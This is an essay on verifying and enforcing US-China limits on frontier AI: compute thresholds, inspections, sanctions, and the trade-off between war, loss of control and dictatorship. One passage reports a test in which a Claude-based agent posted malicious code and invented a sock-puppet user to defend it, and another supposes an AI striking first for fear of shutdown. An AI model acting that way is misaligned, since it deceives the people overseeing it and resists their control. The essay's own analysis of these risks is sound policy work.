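A few years may be too long to wait if AI progress continues at its recent pace. A government that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on cruder checks, such as counting chips and stationing inspectors in data centres. These checks suit simple rules. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power, but they would need much more access to check compliance with a rule that allows some kinds of training and forbids others. The first agreement might therefore have to be stricter than either country would like, because a milder one would be too hard to verify.

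Researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to study how the two countries could check shared safety commitments. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), reports that the methods vary in maturity and still need testing and discussion with officials and companies.

### Secrets that inspections could expose

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much more pessimistic. In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to tell what it was for. AI is also spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces, so doing so could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

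Nuclear technology differs from AI in that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) sees more to learn from the agency and examines each of its methods to see which could guide AI verification.

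The American company Anthropic has already faced the conflict between openness and secrecy. It said it had redacted confidential information from METR's report that "could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would probably see far less than METR did. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. The neutral data centre would also share conclusions while keeping the evidence confidential, but computers would replace the evaluator, whom both countries would otherwise have to trust.

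Vaynman and Volpe would make military AI easy to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They point out that American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles once looked much alike on the launch pad. By the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos while their space agencies kept launching from above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. An "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies could create a similar difference by requiring military AI to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. Companies might join to avoid losing customers, just as the American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

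The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose could make a crisis less confusing, for example by helping a navy tell an armed drone ship from a cargo vessel. It would do little to prevent a war over superintelligence, since a civilian company might build the most dangerous system. Vaynman and Volpe say their plan works only if cheating brings only a small or brief advantage and the first country with AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. If those conditions hold, governments already have little reason to start a preventive war.

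Their objection is strongest against inspections of models and code. It is weaker against a limit on the number of chips, because counting chips reveals much less. But a chip count becomes less informative as algorithms improve.

### Why a fixed limit would not last

Many proposals would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this number as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to agree on a better rule. But the number of operations is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

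Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been higher. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders often have little information to work from, and about half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no estimate of training compute.

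Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It assumes 90 days of training on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, with each chip using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| When training starts | Operations needed | H100 chips needed | Power needed |
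|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

A power company or an analyst using satellite images could easily notice the data centre in the first row. The one in the third row would fit inside an ordinary office building, and its chips would cost about $28 million at 2025 prices.

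A fixed training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would already fail to cover most of this year's Claude models. A limit of 10²⁵ would stop someone from reproducing a 10²⁶ model for about 15 months, and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would do so for about two and a half years. After four years, the 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored could train such a model in under five months.

Anthropic has changed its own advice for this reason. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company treated 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported a California AI law, but since June has recommended that regulators use 10²⁵. He thinks they should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

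This problem is especially serious for Plan A, the ten-year slowdown in which companies would publish their algorithms while governments monitored the large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is safe only if there are too few unmonitored chips to make dangerous use of the published research. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. If one took 3 × 10²⁶ and recent discoveries have cut the compute needed for training to a third, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶. That leaves some time, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threefold difference lasts only about seven months.

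The table could also be too pessimistic. The sixfold annual gain comes from a world in which thousands of researchers test new ideas on enormous numbers of chips. An agreement that restricted both would slow progress. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Reproducing an old model is also easier than building superintelligence, which may need far more than 10²⁶ operations. But if AI does more of the research, efficiency could improve faster than sixfold a year.

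Governments could lower the limit every year. To match a sixfold yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²² after two years, and it would restrict more ordinary research as it fell. MIRI's proposed ban on some research would slow those gains, but it would be the hardest part of the treaty to check because inspectors can't count ideas, though they can interview scientists and protect whistleblowers.

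Another option is to measure progress more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan is interested but warns that the measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as coding and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

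Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the company's computing power goes to serving customers. Auditors would check detailed logs of what every chip was doing. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show that a company had slowed down a lot, but not to rule out a dangerous secret project, because 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about seven weeks.

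### Missiles and germs

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so American inspectors X-rayed missile canisters leaving the factory.

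George Shultz, the American secretary of state, admitted in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked anyway because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the nuclear balance. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a weapons programme partly hidden behind civilian drug and vaccine research. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections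 would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats, the problem Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

Large AI data centres, like missile factories, are expensive, hard to hide and full of equipment that inspectors can count. AI research is harder to monitor because, as in biology, a small team can work in an ordinary building and the same knowledge has peaceful uses. As algorithms improve, AI development depends less on large data centres and becomes harder to monitor, which is a strong reason to agree on limits early. A single violation could also matter more than it would for missiles or biological weapons, because one successful secret project might be enough to make an AI agreement fail, whereas a little cheating would not have undermined the INF Treaty.

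### From sanctions to force

A treaty could set out escalating responses for when inspectors find a violation, starting with a demand for an explanation and an inspection. If the accused country refused, the others could cut off its access to new chips and shared AI systems, then impose wider economic sanctions. Next, they could seize shipments of chips or disable the project with a cyberattack, and as a last step, bomb the data centre.

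The lower steps might be enough against most countries, because they can't make advanced chips themselves. Sanctions have a mixed record, though. They helped bring Iran to a nuclear deal in 2015 but did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. One useful feature of the Iran deal was that a single participant could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto, as Britain, France and Germany did in 2025. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let the United States or China block a decision against itself.

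Either country would be hard to punish, even without a veto. China makes some of its own chips, and nobody could safely bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. The most believable penalty for cheating is that the other country will stop holding back too.

That threat works only if inspectors find the cheating early enough. Suppose a secret project needs 18 months to build superintelligence, inspectors take six months to find it, and the other country then needs nine months to catch up. The cheat gains nothing, because its rival catches up after 15 months, three months before the secret project would finish. If better algorithms cut the secret project to 12 months, the cheat finishes three months before its rival can catch up. A country deciding whether to sign would want to know how much time it would have to spare after catching up, and how fast that margin was shrinking.

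Hardware could help enforce an agreement. Harack and colleagues discuss licensing systems, and a chip could, for example, stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. This would be much safer than bombing, but it would take years to introduce. Each country would also worry that its rival might use the system to shut down its economy, so the two would have to agree on who controlled the licences and where.

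### Could enforcement start the war?

A treaty that permits military force could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Governments would have to plan attacks on each other's data centres, and a mistaken report could lead them to carry one out. An aggressive government could also use the treaty as an excuse to attack.

Another danger is that attacking a country can make its weapons work harder to monitor, as happened in Iran. Iran had belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, and Vaynman and Volpe think the treaty's inspections made it much harder for Iran to hide its nuclear work. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about what remained of its programme. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again. An attack on China, which unlike Iran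 has nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that governments might attack each other's AI projects even without one. In a race without rules, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, perhaps on poor information and with superintelligence only weeks away. An agreement could set a much earlier limit that everyone knew. An accused country could then invite inspectors in to clear its name, and a small violation would not threaten anyone's survival. Rival countries would also have less to fear if neither was openly building superintelligence.

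The reply is convincing only if false or unresolved accusations are uncommon. Suppose a race has a 5% chance of leading to war, and one in ten serious accusations under an agreement leads to war. If the agreement has a 20% chance of producing a serious accusation, the risk of war is 2%. If poor verification raises that chance to 60%, the risk of war is 6%, which is higher than in a race.

Good rules about evidence could keep the risk down. In the earlier example, three methods each had a 60% chance of detecting a secret project. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of flagging an innocent country.

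| When to respond | Chance of catching a secret project | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one method raises an alarm | 94% | 14% |
| At least two methods raise an alarm | 65% | 0.7% |

A single alarm should therefore be enough to trigger an inspection but never an attack. The situation would be most dangerous if the accused country refused to admit inspectors, since it might be hiding a superintelligence project or only protecting military secrets. A neutral data centre would be especially valuable then, because an innocent country could use it to prove it had followed the rules without revealing anything else to its rival.

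## How should war be weighed against loss of control and dictatorship?

An agreement to limit AI could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI but slightly raise the risk of war, because countries might use force to uphold it. Someone who cared only about preventing war would have to reject such an agreement. Others would accept it because they think losing control would be worse than a war.

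The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) warns that if two nuclear powers fought a major conventional war, hundreds of millions of lives could depend on keeping it from escalating. In his 2023 guide for 80,000 Hours, Clare estimated the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, but the chance that a war would cause human extinction this century at no more than 1%.

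### Losing control of AI

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. This could happen by accident, or because someone deliberately released an AI that acts on its own.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and that even the American president could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he considers a takeover in that time "something like a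 coin flip".

Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

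Christiano worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores, which is different from wanting to help people. One of his examples comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human stood in its way, it invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable.

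Other experts have given high estimates. Scher and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei, who has said 10% to 25%. Surveys usually produce lower numbers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

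A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives their median estimates.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Christiano's estimate for a single year is ten times the panel's highest figure for 2030. Part of the gap comes from the difference in what was estimated, since AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity. The survey also ended before the rapid AI progress in the second half of 2026.

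Forecasters' past mistakes are a reason to take the second row seriously. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews predictions about three AI tests. Experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that AI models later reached, while superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had given 7% to 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters again underestimated progress over the past 18 months, and that AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Someone can underestimate progress without underestimating danger, but the panel itself thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely.

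The direct evidence is still thin. The Singapore Consensus considers current AI not capable enough to cause a loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds growing evidence of deceptive abilities, but not enough to tell whether today's systems will develop into something people cannot control. Christiano's figures and the much lower ones are therefore well-informed individuals' judgements. Even so, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

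### Lasting dictatorship

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power indefinitely, and Katzke and Futerman fear that winning a race could bring one to power in the United States. Both dangers are hard to quantify.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. On average, they gave an 18% chance that AI would concentrate power and wealth with catastrophic results by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the collapse of democracy, so the 18% is not the probability of a world dictatorship.

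The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. This would be a disaster for the people living there, but countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before.

Recovering from a dictatorship could be harder if the dictator had superintelligence. Foreign rivals would still limit the dictator's power, unless one country had a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. People who fear permanent dictatorship therefore have a reason to want several independent powers to survive, even if rivalry between those powers makes war more likely.

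### Misuse by small groups

Terrorists or criminals could use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons by 2030 at 21%. They also chose this risk more often than any other as one of their three greatest concerns.

In a separate study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, most of whom had doctorates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. Over ten years, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 3% to about 14%.

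A human-caused epidemic might kill far fewer people than a world war, but it would be harder to deter, because a terrorist group has no cities that a state could threaten in return. Even if the United States and China ended their rivalry, they would still face this danger and would have to control who could use the most capable AI.

### What people would lose by waiting

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths, nearly as many as in the Second World War.

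Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. On these assumptions, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 3.75 points. Neither assumption about medicine is a forecast, but the calculation suggests that a long delay is justified only if it improves safety substantially.

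Waiting could also leave the world exposed to war for longer. Clare's estimate of a one-in-three chance of great-power war before 2050 implies a yearly risk of about 1.5%, or about 14% over a ten-year delay. This risk counts against delay only if advanced AI would otherwise have made the world more peaceful, and nobody knows whether it would.

### How the dangers compare

Going by the surveys, a great-power war is probably more likely than a permanent loss of control. But most great-power wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, while people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get another chance. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent loss of power, which is at least five times Clare's estimate for extinction through war. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers' question had no deadline and included outcomes that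 people might survive.

The dangers also overlap. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. Some experts argued that AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe, which would include a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that losing control could resemble a war. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down, so both could have a reason to strike first.

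Governments should also consider how much they can do about each danger. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks.

| Cause of a catastrophe by 2030 | With no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
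| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts thought practical steps could nearly halve the danger from misaligned AI, though they may have had different safeguards in mind, and the study had no separate category for great-power war. Clare thinks the chance of war is much harder to reduce. A government can also adopt some AI safeguards alone, but it needs at least one other government's cooperation to keep the peace. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

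### Where the goals agree

Often a government does not have to choose between preventing war and preventing loss of control or dictatorship. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four broad strategies on the risks they would bring. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Dictatorship or another lasting bad outcome |
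|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No other strategy is rated better than the halt on any of the four risks. If these ratings are right, people with very different priorities should all support it. But the ratings are only judgements, and they apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to put into practice.

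Even without a full halt, a slower race would give researchers more time and give rivals less reason to fear each other. The experts' estimate for competition between developers or states also fell the most of the four estimates in the earlier table. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants a new détente between the United States and China, based on AI arms control. He thinks this would also reduce the pressure on American companies to compete ruthlessly.

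More openness about accidents, test results and large AI projects could reassure a rival, warn researchers about a dangerous system and make it harder for a small group to seize power in secret. But publishing how powerful models are built could help terrorists, so the case for openness is stronger for safety findings than for model designs.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He told Patel that if a company with weak security slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its work and carry on. According to Constantin, Christiano estimates that fixing this could take six to 12 months and admits that few people share his view. Such a pause could make a later slowdown easier and delay any sudden shift in power. But after the pause, rivals might find heavily guarded AI projects more frightening, which is why supporters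 of MAIM worry about too much protection.

### Where they conflict

The goals conflict most clearly over using force to stop a dangerous project. Suppose a secret project has a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control. Bombing it would cut that chance to 10% but carry a 15% chance of starting a war. Someone who cares only about preventing war should leave the project alone, while someone who cares only about loss of control should bomb it. If both outcomes are equally bad, bombing does more harm than good, because it adds 15 percentage points of war risk to remove 10 points of loss-of-control risk. If loss of control is twice as bad as war, bombing is the better choice.

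Governments can also keep the peace by giving in. If China threatened war rather than let inspectors into a military data centre, the United States could stop demanding inspections. That might prevent a war this year but allow China to build an AI system that no one could control. Concessions can also fail to prevent war, as Britain found with Hitler. A government that cared only about peace would have to accept a foreign dictatorship if the only alternative was to fight.

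A joint project creates a conflict between safety and freedom. If the United States and China built superintelligence together, neither would have to fear the other getting it first, and their researchers could take their time. But whoever controlled the project would have no outside rival to hold them back. Rendall and colleagues compare such plans with early proposals for an international monopoly on atomic energy, and think the plans face some of the same obstacles. Giving each country a veto would make it harder for anyone to seize control, but it could also cause a deadlock just when the project needed a quick decision.

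Barnett and Scher consider four strategies and don't rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as dictatorship, as low for any of them. Even the halt strategy needs authorities with power over chips and research. Someone whose main fear is dictatorship may therefore oppose a strong agreement that would reduce the other dangers.

### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. A government must choose between racing and an agreement, and at most one of war, loss of control and dictatorship can happen.

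| Outcome | Racing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| War | 5% | 8% |
| Loss of control | 15% | 5% |
| Dictatorship | 10% | 12% |
| None of these | 70% | 75% |

The agreement brings more risk of war than a race does, because countries might fight over a violation, and more risk of dictatorship, because it gives officials new powers. A government that considered only war or only dictatorship would therefore race. If war, loss of control and dictatorship are equally bad, the agreement is better, since its total risk is 25%, compared with 30% for a race.

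The result depends heavily on how likely racing is to cause a loss of control. If that risk were 10% rather than 15%, the two choices would be equally good. At 8%, racing would be better, with a total risk of 23%. Someone who trusts the leading country to slow down in time can therefore favour racing without caring any less about safety.

The government could also consider war worse than the other two disasters. With the original numbers, war would have to be more than about 2.7 times as bad as either of them for racing to be the better choice. Someone who expects a war to leave many survivors, and a loss of control to leave none, would give war less weight and prefer the agreement even more strongly.

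Better verification could remove the trade-off between avoiding war and avoiding loss of control or dictatorship. If it reduced the agreement's risk of war from 8% to 4%, even a government that considered only the risk of war would choose the agreement.

### What those who put war first can reply

People who put war first can reply that a war makes every other danger worse. Frightened survivors might rush to build AI, and a government might keep its emergency powers after the fighting ended. This is a good reason to count a war as worse than its death toll alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything else. Even if every war in the example also led to a loss of control and so counted twice, the agreement would still be slightly better, with 33 points of harm compared with 35 for racing.

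The reply is stronger if it includes hostility short of war. But racing causes hostility too, and people worried about loss of control also want less racing.

Another reply is that rivals can agree to prevent war even when they disagree about AI. The record supports this, because American and Chinese leaders have made promises about nuclear weapons and AI incidents but none to limit what AI can do. This is a good reason to begin negotiations with measures against war, but much weaker evidence of which danger is worse, because governments agree most easily on steps that require them to give up little. The rivals also share an interest in keeping control of AI, even if they don't yet take the danger of losing it equally seriously.

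Finally, a government can take some steps to prevent war without settling the argument about alignment. A crisis hotline and a rule that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons are worth having even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. But a government that has to choose between racing and an agreement can't easily avoid the argument. If it looks only at the risk of war, it treats the risk of losing control as the same either way. It can make a reasonable choice without knowing the exact risk. If it thought the risk of losing control in the example's race was equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 25%, the average would be 15%, and with equal weights it should still choose the agreement.
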